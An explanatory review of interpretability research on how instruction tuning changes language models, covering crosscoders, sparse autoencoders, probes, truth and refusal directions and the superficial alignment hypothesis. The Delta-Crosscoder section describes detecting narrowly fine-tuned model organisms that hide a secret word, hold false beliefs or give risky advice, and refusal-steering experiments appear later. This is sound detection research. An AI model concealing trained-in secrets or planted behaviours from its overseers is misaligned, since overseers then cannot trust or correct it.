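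This did not work in the small models Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, where adding the instruct model's vectors to the base version had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Size may not be the cause, because the method adds the vector at a fixed relative depth, which may not suit every model, and Meta produced the Llama 3.2 models partly by distillation (training them to imitate larger models). Until someone repeats the test on other small models, it is unsafe to assume that a task vector from an instruct model will work in its base version.

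*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), by Stolfo and colleagues, also moves vectors between models, and Davidson and colleagues regard their own results at 7 to 8 billion parameters as consistent with it. *SAIF* (2025) instead steers with latents from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into concept-like directions. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it, because a large enough change to the activations may produce the same answer through a different mechanism.

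### Can a probe tell whether the model will comply?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues' probe identified the task with 98% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure whether the model did the task. A model might correctly represent a request for one word and still write a paragraph.

Researchers can train a probe on other labels in the same way. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Llama 3 8B, and that works best in the middle layers. A probe for compliance would use labels that record whether the model's response followed the instruction. In *Do LLMs internally "know" when they follow instructions?*, Heo and colleagues (2024) looked for a single dimension of the activations linked to following instructions.

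A probe trained to predict whether a model will follow an instruction could succeed by detecting only the type of instruction. This could happen if, for example, the model usually obeys requests for lower-case text but often exceeds word limits. A fairer test would compare responses that follow a given instruction with responses that don't, then check the probe on types of instruction it was not trained on. Steering the model along the probe's direction would show whether that direction affects compliance or only predicts it.

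### Two exploratory experiments

Two informal studies, posted on online forums by individual researchers, examine single instructions in more detail. One compares how the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B handle an instruction to rephrase the adjective in "The quick fox jumps over the dog". The instruct model gave "swift" a logit 7.37 higher than "quick", while the base model gave "quick" a logit 1.02 higher than "swift". An attention head in the second-to-last layer suppressed the repeated word in both models, contributing 2.13 logits in the base model and 5.7 in the instruct model. Copying this head's output from the instruct model into the base model closed about 20% of the gap between them, and no other single head closed more than 6%.

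Tuning seems to have reweighted a head that already performed this function, but the study tested only one sentence structure and patched one head at a time. The head also comes so late in the model that it probably helps carry out the instruction and reveals little about how the model recognises it.

The other study examines Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat and Qwen3 0.6B. After a series of factual questions, both models named the capital of the United States correctly when told to think step by step, but tended to answer "New York" when told to reply in one word. In the Qwen1.5 model, an attention head that favoured the wrong answer attended to the words "one" and "word" in the instruction. The study interprets this as a switch between a careful and a shallow way of answering.

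The evidence for a switch is weak. The study used very few questions and did not examine the heads when the one-word answer was correct, even though the Qwen1.5 model named Germany's capital correctly under both instructions. The same head might attend to "one" and "word" in those cases too. Adding the average difference between the two conditions to the step-by-step prompt produced the error, but subtracting it from the one-word prompt did not remove it. The study included no base model for comparison, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning created the problem.

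## Which internal features appear only after tuning?

Very few features appear only after tuning, at least in Gemma 2 2B. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the middle layer of the model's base and instruct versions with one shared set of 73,728 concept-like directions. Only 134 of these belong almost entirely to the instruct version. An earlier method gave 3,176, but most of those were artefacts of its training loss.

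Some of the 134 features respond to one type of request, such as summary requests, so they may carry some of the same information as an instruction vector.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a residual stream rarely have a clear meaning, probably because a model represents many more concepts than the stream has dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network used to find meaningful directions instead. Its encoder converts an activation into thousands of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a corresponding direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original activation. A *latent* is a direction together with the number that measures its activity.

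Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations and penalizes the use of many latents at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and work out what those texts have in common.

Comparing two models this way is awkward because each training run produces a somewhat different set of latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *crosscoder*, which learns a single set of latents for both models.

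### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder takes the activations of the base model, $h^B$, and the instruct model, $h^I$, at the same layer and on the same text. A single encoder uses both to compute one activity for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \max\left(0,\; e_j^B \cdot h^B + e_j^I \cdot h^I + b_j\right)$$

Each model has its own decoder, so every latent has two directions, $d_j^B$ and $d_j^I$. With constant terms left out, the rebuilt activations are

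$$\hat h^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B, \qquad \hat h^I = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^I$$

Training minimises the errors in both, plus a penalty whose strength is $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lVert h^I - \hat h^I \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^B \rVert + \lVert d_j^I \rVert \right)$$

If a concept exists only in the instruct model, its base direction does not reduce the error but still adds to the penalty, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The lengths, or norms, of the two directions should therefore show which model uses the latent. Minder and colleagues compare them with

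$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^I \rVert - \lVert d_j^B \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^I \rVert, \lVert d_j^B \rVert\right)}\right)$$

They call a latent *base-only* if $\Delta$ is at most 0.1, *shared* if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *chat-only* if it is at least 0.9. The table shows four invented latents.

| Latent | Base norm | Instruct norm | $\Delta$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
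| A | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.55 | Shared |
| B | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Chat-only |
| C | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Base-only |
| D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | None |

Latent D exists in both models but is twice as strong after tuning, which is consistent with tuning reweighting existing concepts. None of the three labels covers latent D.

The penalty itself favors latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent has a norm of 1.0 in one model and 0.1 in the other. Shrinking the smaller norm to zero reduces the sum of the norms by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the same change would reduce it by only 0.005, from 1.005 to 1.0. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this alternative penalty does not produce latents that belong to one model.

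Lindsey and colleagues first tried the method, with 1 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic. The norms fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each version. Nearly all the shared latents pointed the same way in both versions, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that here the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

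Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced this last problem to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is double that of an equally useful model-specific one. When latents are limited, a model-specific latent survives training only if it is active often, which it may achieve by combining unrelated concepts. In smaller Claude models, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In simulations, this difference was absent when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true concepts, but it appeared with 1,024 latents for 700 concepts.

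To fix this, they reserve about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared concepts and reduce the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. The reserved latents capture much of what the models have in common, and the model-specific ones become easier to interpret.

### How a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained their crosscoders on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat, using activations from the middle of each model's 26 layers. With the original loss, known as L1, they classified 3,176 latents as chat-only and 1,437 as base-only. They found two ways this loss can make a concept look chat-only when the base model also has it.

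The first is *complete shrinkage*, which affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. If a concept has strength $s$ in a model and the latent contributes $c$, the loss is $(s - c)^2 + \lambda c$. This is lowest when $c = s - \lambda/2$, or when $c = 0$ if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. In an invented example with $\lambda = 1$, a concept has strength 1.0 in the instruct model and 0.4 in the base model. The best contribution is 0.5 in the instruct model and zero in the base model, so $\Delta$ is exactly 1 even though the concept is present in the base model.

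In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one concept with two latents, one for each model. Suppose the concept's direction has norm 1 in both models and its activation is 3. A shared latent adds a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 times $\lambda$. A chat-only and a base-only latent each add 3 × 1 = 3 times $\lambda$, for the same total. Since the pair also reconstructs the activations equally well, the loss is the same as with the shared latent.

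If the two models use a concept on partly different texts, the clearest description needs three latents, one for texts where both use it and one for each model's remaining texts. Splitting the concept into one latent per model achieves the same loss with only two. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active on different texts. Tuning seems to have kept these concepts but changed when the model uses them.

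### Testing the candidates

To find the artefacts, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly new latent was present in the base model. For a latent $j$ and a set of target activations $y_i$, they found the multiple of the latent that best fits the target:

$$\beta_j = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^I - y_i \right\rVert^2$$

*Latent scaling* uses the test statistic $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{instruct}}$, which is near 0 for a concept that only the instruct model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. If the base model has the concept on only a quarter of the texts where the latent is active, but as strongly as the instruct model on those texts, $\nu_j$ is 0.25.

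They computed the ratio with two kinds of target:

- The error ratio uses what the other latents fail to rebuild. A high value reveals complete shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept is left over. In the invented example, the leftovers are 0.4 and 1.0, and the ratio is 0.4.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activations. A high value reveals latent decoupling, because another latent has already supplied the concept to the base model.

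A latent counts as specific to the instruct model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 latents did not meet both criteria.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK* sparsity, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. It keeps only the strongest latent activities across a batch of tokens, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the others to zero. Without a penalty on small norms, training no longer pushes a weak base direction all the way to zero. Splitting a shared concept between two latents also now takes up two of the limited places instead of one.

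The table compares the two crosscoders on three pairs of models. A false latent is one labelled chat-only with a ratio above 0.6.

| Model | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |

The figure of 134 depends on the cut-off for $\Delta$. If latents are counted by the ratios instead, Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 with values below 0.2 and 979 with values below 0.4, compared with 13 and 201 in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK also favours shared latents, since it prefers a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model to one that lowers it by 1.0 in the instruct model alone. It may therefore have missed some features that are new in the instruct model. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget,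 they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the tests did not increase.

About 62,000 of the BatchTopK latents are shared, and about 11,000 (15%) have none of the three labels. Minder and colleagues largely did not study these groups, although the 11,000 would include latents like the invented D. They did find that shared concepts tend to have larger norms in the instruct model. This general strengthening is consistent with reweighting.

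### What the new latents respond to

The 134 latents in Gemma 2 2B are much easier to interpret than the model-specific latents in Claude. Minder and colleagues describe 15 of them. Several distinguish types of request:

- One reaches an activity of 101 when the user asks for a summary of a passage, but only 17 when the request is to critique the same passage.
- Others respond to requests to rewrite a text, to requests for detail, and to the length of answer the user wants.

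Another group of latents concerns the model's position in a conversation. A latent for personal questions has an activity of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Two latents respond when the user states something false, and others respond when the request lacks necessary information or needs information the model cannot access. The false-statement latents may contribute to a result from Pandere and colleagues, who found that instruct models followed bare false statements less often than base models did. Nobody has tested this connection, and Pandere and colleagues did not study Gemma 2 2B.

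Five of the 15 latents relate to refusal. For example, one activates on a request for bomb-making instructions, while another activates on a hostile remark about French people but not on the bomb request. Minder and colleagues added some of these latents to the instruct model's activations while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful requests added, the model first wrote that it could not give instructions for making cheese at home. With the latent for stereotypes added at five times its maximum activity, it wrote a warning about generalisations. In both cases it then explained how to make cheese, so the latents affected the opening of the answer more than the rest.

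About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on chat-template tokens. This agrees with Loos and Eberle's finding that trained behaviours can depend on a few template positions. It is also a reason for caution in calling these latents new, because part of the difference may come from the base model's unfamiliarity with these tokens.

### How much of the behaviour do they restore?

A latent can be specific to the instruct model without affecting the model's output. To test whether selected latents had an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the latents' contributions, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the instruct model. Without the added latents, this hybrid is one of the combinations of early and late layers that Zhou tested. Minder and colleagues compared the hybrid's next-token probabilities with the instruct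 model's on 512 conversations with answers from the instruct model. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The gap was more than three times as large in these early tokens, which set the form of the answer. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so the one trained with the L1 loss had captured the difference between the models, but its latents were poorly labelled.

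To test the labels, the researchers ranked the latents by $\Delta$, took the top 3,176 from each crosscoder and added either the upper or the lower half. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50% of the early gap and the lower half closed 6%. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling, the upper half was nearly as effective as the BatchTopK upper half. This is good evidence that latent scaling identifies the latents that matter.

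Fewer than a tenth of the 1,588 latents in the upper half are among the 134. The rest have a $\Delta$ below 0.9, so the base model has at least a weak version of them. Much of the restored behaviour may therefore come from concepts that tuning strengthened.

The crosscoder also misses a good deal. Over whole answers, its latents restored slightly less of the behaviour than the part of the instruct model's activations that it failed to reconstruct. Copying the instruct model's activations at the template tokens alone, without any dictionary, worked at least as well as adding the best half of the latents.

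The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that tuning created from an existing one that tuning made active on different texts, because it computes one activity per latent for both models. Minder and colleagues regard this as an open problem. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer a possible way around it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They take a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before fine-tuning and keep training it, so researchers can follow how each latent changes.

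### Base dictionaries that work on instruct models

If tuning leaves most concepts unchanged, a dictionary trained on a base model should also describe its instruct version. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, using ordinary sparse autoencoders as the dictionaries. They replaced the instruct model's middle-layer activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions of them, then measured how well the model still predicted general text.

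In Mistral 7B Instruct, the normal loss was 1.70, and setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37. A dictionary trained on the base model gave almost the same loss as one trained on the instruct model, though the base dictionary used more latents at a time. The results for the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B were similar.

The dictionary did not transfer between the base and instruct versions of Gemma 1 2B, the predecessor of the model that Minder and colleagues studied. Kissane and colleagues attribute this failure to the unusually large difference between the two versions' weights. Transfer worked in a model a quarter as large, so size alone does not determine whether a dictionary transfers.

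Even where the transfer worked, the researchers had to exclude a few activations with extreme norms. These made up less than 1% of activations and occurred mainly at the marker that begins a text, at line breaks and in the first few positions. Each dictionary reconstructed the other model's extreme activations so badly that the errors spread to later tokens. However, training the Mistral base dictionary on another 5 million tokens of the instruct model's activations made it about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million, even with no activations excluded.

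These results are compatible with a few new latents. The main test used general text without a chat template, where latents for summary requests or template tokens would rarely be active, so a dictionary could lack all of them and still score well. Kissane and colleagues also tested Mistral on about 50 instructions from Alpaca. Both dictionaries reconstructed these activations less accurately than those from general text, but the base dictionary again did about as well as the one trained on the tuned model. This is better evidence that the base model's features persist during instruction following, but it comes from few examples and a larger model.

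### Narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders have been less successful at finding new latents after training on a narrow subject. Minder and colleagues used the BatchTopK crosscoder to compare Gemma 2 2B's instruct version with a version trained further on medical text, and found no latents specific to the medical model. They also found none in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after additional reinforcement learning on reasoning. Either these models contain no new concepts, or the method is not sensitive enough to find them.

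Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue for the second explanation. A narrow change is small and appears on few texts, so describing it barely lowers the total error, and shared concepts take up the budget. Their method adds a loss for the difference between the models. If $h^S$ and $h^F$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning and $N$ is the set of latents not reserved for shared concepts, the added term is

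$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^F - h^S) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left( d_j^F - d_j^S \right) \right\rVert^2$$

The method reserves 20% of the latents for shared concepts and leaves these out of the sum, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. To make weak differences more visible, the researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers.

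Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with known narrow training, such as learning false facts about baking, hiding a secret word or giving risky financial advice. Each test examined the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. A test counted as a success if changing a latent's strength changed the trained behaviour and the texts that activated the latent most made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the method with reserved shared latents on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

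The latents also affected the starting models, which had not yet had the narrow training. One starting model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when Kassem and colleagues added the latent from the model with false baking beliefs. Its later layers could therefore already respond to that direction before the narrow training. The effect was weaker with the latent from a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Adding that latent made the starting model talk more about animals in general, but it showed no clear preference for cats.

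As a control, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method produced no false difference. This test is easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing two versions with different but irrelevant training would be a harder test.

Delta-Crosscoder may not work as well on broad instruction tuning. The experiments it describes in detail start from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, most of them already instruction-tuned. The researchers knew which behaviour had been trained, and in most cases one or two latents explained it. Instruction tuning changes many behaviours at once, so examining three latents would miss most of them. Nearly every pair of answers would also differ in format, and the added loss might mostly capture that difference.

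## Does tuning change what a model knows, or only how it answers?

The latents that appear only in the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B respond mainly to the kind of request and the state of the conversation, as we would expect if tuning taught a model how to answer without changing its knowledge. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and alignment, the paper's word for the tuning that follows, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question in the style of a quiz, a forum thread or a textbook, and on this view tuning only makes it answer in the style of a helpful assistant.

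The evidence supports the claim about knowledge fairly well, at least for widely known facts, but it supports only a weaker version of the claim about capabilities.

### Tuning on a thousand examples

If tuning teaches only a format, a small number of good examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a large model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. They tuned it on 1,000 examples, 750 of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of an AI assistant.

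Crowd workers then compared the tuned model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems, as they stood in April 2023. They judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback. They also tended to prefer it to a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples. The model could hold a conversation of several turns even though its training set contained none, and adding 30 such conversations greatly improved this ability.

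These results show that tuning on 1,000 examples can bring out good answers. Zhou and colleagues also regard them as strong support for their hypothesis, but the comparison is a weak test of what the model knows, because a preference between two answers depends heavily on style.

### The words that change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares how the base and tuned models rank the possible next tokens at each position in an answer. At most positions, both models rank the same token first. They differ mainly on linking words, safety disclaimers and other matters of style, and tuning affects the early tokens most. Minder and colleagues likewise found that the gap between base and instruct behaviour was largest at the start of an answer.

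However, counting positions understates the change. Both models rank the next token after the same partial answer, which the tuned model wrote, so the base model benefits from the tuned model's earlier choices. Suppose that in a 100-token answer, the base model is certain to choose the tuned model's token at 95 positions but gives it a probability of only 0.1 at the other five. On its own, the base model would write the whole answer about once in 100,000 attempts. If one of those five tokens begins a refusal, the rest of the answer depends on it.

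The same study includes a test that doesn't depend on partial answers. Its method, URIAL, puts an explanation of the task and a few examples before the user's request. With this prompt, a base model can follow instructions without any change to its weights.

### Tuning on answers alone

If a base model already knows which answer fits which instruction, the tuning data should not need to include instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) tests this with *response tuning*, which trains a model on answers alone, using the usual loss. This training does not reward the model for matching answers to instructions. The models still followed instructions afterward, so they must have learned most of the link between instructions and answers in pre-training.

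The answers were still examples of what a good assistant writes, so the models might have learned the general form of a desirable response from them. To test this, the researchers trained models on narrow data such as poems, recipes or worked solutions to maths problems. This training also led the models to follow instructions in general, rather than answer every request with a poem or produce nonsense.

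The result supports the view that base models already have the ability, but it fits poorly with the claim that tuning teaches a format. Poems are the wrong format for most requests, so the models cannot have learned the right one from these examples. A much less specific change may be enough, such as a weaker tendency to continue the user's text.

*Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) varies the facts in the training data instead. The researchers first tested what each base model knew by asking it questions, with a few solved examples in the prompt. They then built several instruction datasets that agreed with this knowledge to different degrees. For instance, if a model correctly names Brasília as the capital of Brazil, the Dolly record that gives Rio de Janeiro would conflict with what it knows. By tuning the same model on each dataset, they could separate the effect of new facts from the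 effect of learning how to respond.

They concluded that tuning aligns instructions with knowledge the model already has and does not introduce new knowledge, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025). The original study tests knowledge more directly than LIMA does, because the researchers controlled which facts were new. But a model may fail to express something it knows, so some of the facts they counted as new may have been familiar to it.

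### Scrambled instructions

Alajrami and colleagues kept the instructions in the training data but damaged them. They combined Dolly with two other datasets and deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions. For example, "Translate the sentence into French" might become "Translate sentence French". They left the accompanying passages and the answers unchanged. None of the four base models was small; they had between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

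Models tuned only on damaged instructions did about as well on standard tests as models tuned only on clean ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.0% after tuning on damaged instructions and 65.8% after tuning on clean ones. But the untuned base model also scored 65.8%, so tuning barely changed the score and there was little gain for damaged instructions to undo. The test prompts also included five solved examples, from which a model can work out the task even if it ignores the instruction. The result is therefore better evidence that tuning preserves knowledge than that the wording of instructions doesn't matter.

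A smaller experiment tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset at a time. BIG-Bench Hard tests reasoning, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

| Training data | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Dolly | 62.5% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Dolly, a quarter of instruction words shuffled | 60.6% | 50.5% | 36.2% |
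| Alpaca with answers from GPT-4 | 60.9% | 56.0% | 60.2% |
| The same, all instruction words shuffled | 62.3% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Tuning on Dolly lowered the mathematics score by almost six points, more than the usual variation of about two points between runs. The decline was nearly the same with shuffled instructions, so their wording was probably not the cause. The model may have lost some mathematical ability, or Dolly's short answers, few of which work through a problem, may have made it reason less fully on a test that depends on written steps.

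TruthfulQA scores depended heavily on the answers in the training data. Training on GPT-4's answers nearly doubled the score, even when the instructions were a random sequence of words, while training on Dolly's answers barely changed it. The gain does not necessarily mean the model learned new facts, because a model can also score higher by giving fuller answers and repeating fewer common misconceptions.

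### Do facts stay in the same place?

Test scores can't show whether tuning changes how a model retrieves facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined the internal activations of the base, instruction-tuned and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked whether it was true or false. Then, one layer and one token at a time, they patched in activations from "The city of Paris is in France", a true statement that differs only in its subject. A patch that shifts the answer towards "true" shows where the model holds information that the judgement depends on.

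In every version, the patches that mattered were at the city, the country and the last token. For Llama, the correlation between the base and instruct maps was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. This somewhat overstates the agreement. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so much of the correlation comes from places that have little effect in either model. At individual points, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

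Du and colleagues also patched activations from one model into another. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned models, but activations from the tuned models often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. The new representations do not necessarily contain new facts, however, since the tuned model may represent the same fact in a form that the base model's later layers cannot use.

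One of the seven sets came from the data used for instruction tuning, and its map was just as stable. But the set includes statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", which appear many times in the pretraining data of any base model of this size. The study doesn't test any fact that the model was first trained on during tuning.

### A direction for truth

Du and colleagues next asked whether base and tuned models represent truth itself in the same way. They averaged the activations for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference:

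$$t = \text{mean}(h_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{false}})$$

The resulting directions were very similar in the base, instruction-tuned and instruct versions of Llama. A probe that used the base model's direction also worked on the instruct model. Across six sets of statements, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of a probe using the instruct model's own direction.

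Adding or subtracting the direction can also make a model call a false statement true, or a true one false. On a scale where 1 means a complete reversal, the instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.88 on statements about cities, and the base model's had an effect of 0.90. The two effects differed by no more than 0.04 on any of the six sets. This is strong evidence that tuning preserved the representation, though only for short statements that are plainly true or false.

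### Refusal

Refusal is a harder case for the superficial alignment hypothesis because it involves more than tone and developers deliberately train it. LIMA's thousand training examples included 13 harmful or malicious requests paired with partial or full refusals. The tuned model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

Kissane and colleagues reported that base models also refuse some harmful instructions. Du and colleagues later gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B harmful requests in a simple dialogue format, and it opened 21% of its answers with a typical refusal phrase such as "I can't". The instruct version refused 98% of the time. The base model may have learned to refuse from web text that contains conversations with AI assistants, but neither study establishes where the refusals come from.

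Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction the same way as the truth direction, but with harmful and harmless requests instead of true and false statements. Unlike the truth directions, the refusal directions of the base and tuned Llama models had very low similarity. To test whether the base model's direction still represented refusal after tuning, they added it to the tuned models' activations on harmless requests. The table shows how often the models then refused. Without the added direction, they refused at most 3% of these requests.

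| Tuned model | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 75% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 instruction tuning only | 100% | 85% |

In Llama, the method may explain part of the difference, because the researchers took the base and instruct directions from different token positions and gave only the tuned models their official chat templates. In Qwen and Gemma, they used the same layer and position for both versions and gave the base model a chat-style template too. The base direction still transferred poorly, including in the one small model.

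The two directions may also represent different things. The base model complies with most harmful requests, so its direction probably reflects mainly that the subject is dangerous. In the instruct model, the same comparison also separates prompts the model will refuse from those it will answer. Tuning might connect an existing representation of danger to a new response, which would fit the refusal latents that Minder and colleagues found only in the tuned Gemma 2 2B.

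The last row of the table complicates this account, because the base direction worked well in the Tülu checkpoint. Du and colleagues suggest that this checkpoint refuses too readily, and that preference tuning reduced this tendency in the instruct model. But Meta's instruct model did not come from the Tülu checkpoint, so other differences between the two training recipes could explain the result.

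### Confidence

Tuned models often assign different probabilities to their answers than base models do, and tend to be overconfident. *Entropy neurons* in the last feed-forward layer were a possible explanation, because they change the scale of all the logits while leaving their order almost unchanged. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving both logits lowers this to 0.73, but the first token is still more likely.

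Du and colleagues used only the weights to identify the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model. In all five pairs of models, the base and tuned versions shared eight to ten of these neurons, with nearly the same weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence, but the evidence is too weak for this, because a neuron's activity can change even if its weights don't. A better test would be to measure how active these neurons are on the same prompts before and after tuning.

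### Repeated words

Tuning can also change how a model uses its context in ways that have little to do with facts or style. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) studied *repetition priming*, the effect of having processed a word before. They asked 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to classify words such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each test word appeared four times, with one to 15 other words before each repetition. The models could see the earlier questions and answers.

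The table shows how much the correct answer's lead over the wrong one grew from a word's first appearance to its fourth. The lead is the correct answer's log-probability minus the wrong answer's.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.04 | +3.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +5.59 | +3.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +5.52 | +2.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +5.32 | −4.14 |

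Repetition helped every base model, and the number of words between repetitions made no difference. It helped most instruct models less, and the benefit tended to shrink with distance. In this experiment, the decline was statistically significant in only one of the three small instruct models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In a second experiment, where the models had to complete sentences with a word they had already seen, it was significant in all three. People who did similar tasks also benefited less at longer distances, but repetition never hurt their performance.

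When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models' benefit fell to about 15% of its original size, so these models had gained mainly by copying their previous answer. In the instruct models, the same change usually turned the benefit into a disadvantage. Ren and Wang describe the base models' processing as automatic and the instruct models' as controlled, a distinction from psychology, but copying is a simpler description that fits most of the base models' data.

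Ren and Wang looked for the attention heads responsible by ranking heads on how closely their attention to earlier occurrences of a word predicted the benefit. Ablating each model's top ten heads reduced the benefit from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of Llama 3 8B, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the instruct version. They conclude that instruct models still attend to earlier occurrences but make less use of the information. However, attention hardly predicted the benefit in the instruct models, so the top ten there may be the wrong heads. Ablating the base model's ten heads in the instruct model would be a fairer comparison.

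The chat template is a larger problem because only the instruct models received one. Gupta and colleagues showed that chat format can change how strongly a model responds to a hint, so the template might also change how it responds to an earlier answer. Ren and Wang say only that the difference is associated with the whole post-training process. Even so, the result resembles Pandere and colleagues' finding that, with plain-text input, tuned models are less likely to repeat a false statement from the prompt. Both results suggest that tuning changes how much weight a model gives to its context, which is more than a change in answer format.

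### Can tuning add or remove knowledge?

The training procedure allows a model to learn facts. Kassem and colleagues studied models that had learned false claims about baking from fine-tuning on that subject. But a typical instruction dataset gives a model much less practice on any one fact.

Losses are easier to find. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, often causes models to forget general capabilities. The drop in Llama's mathematics score after training on Dolly could be an example. But a lower score does not prove that the model has lost the ability, since fine-tuning can leave an ability intact beneath a wrapper.

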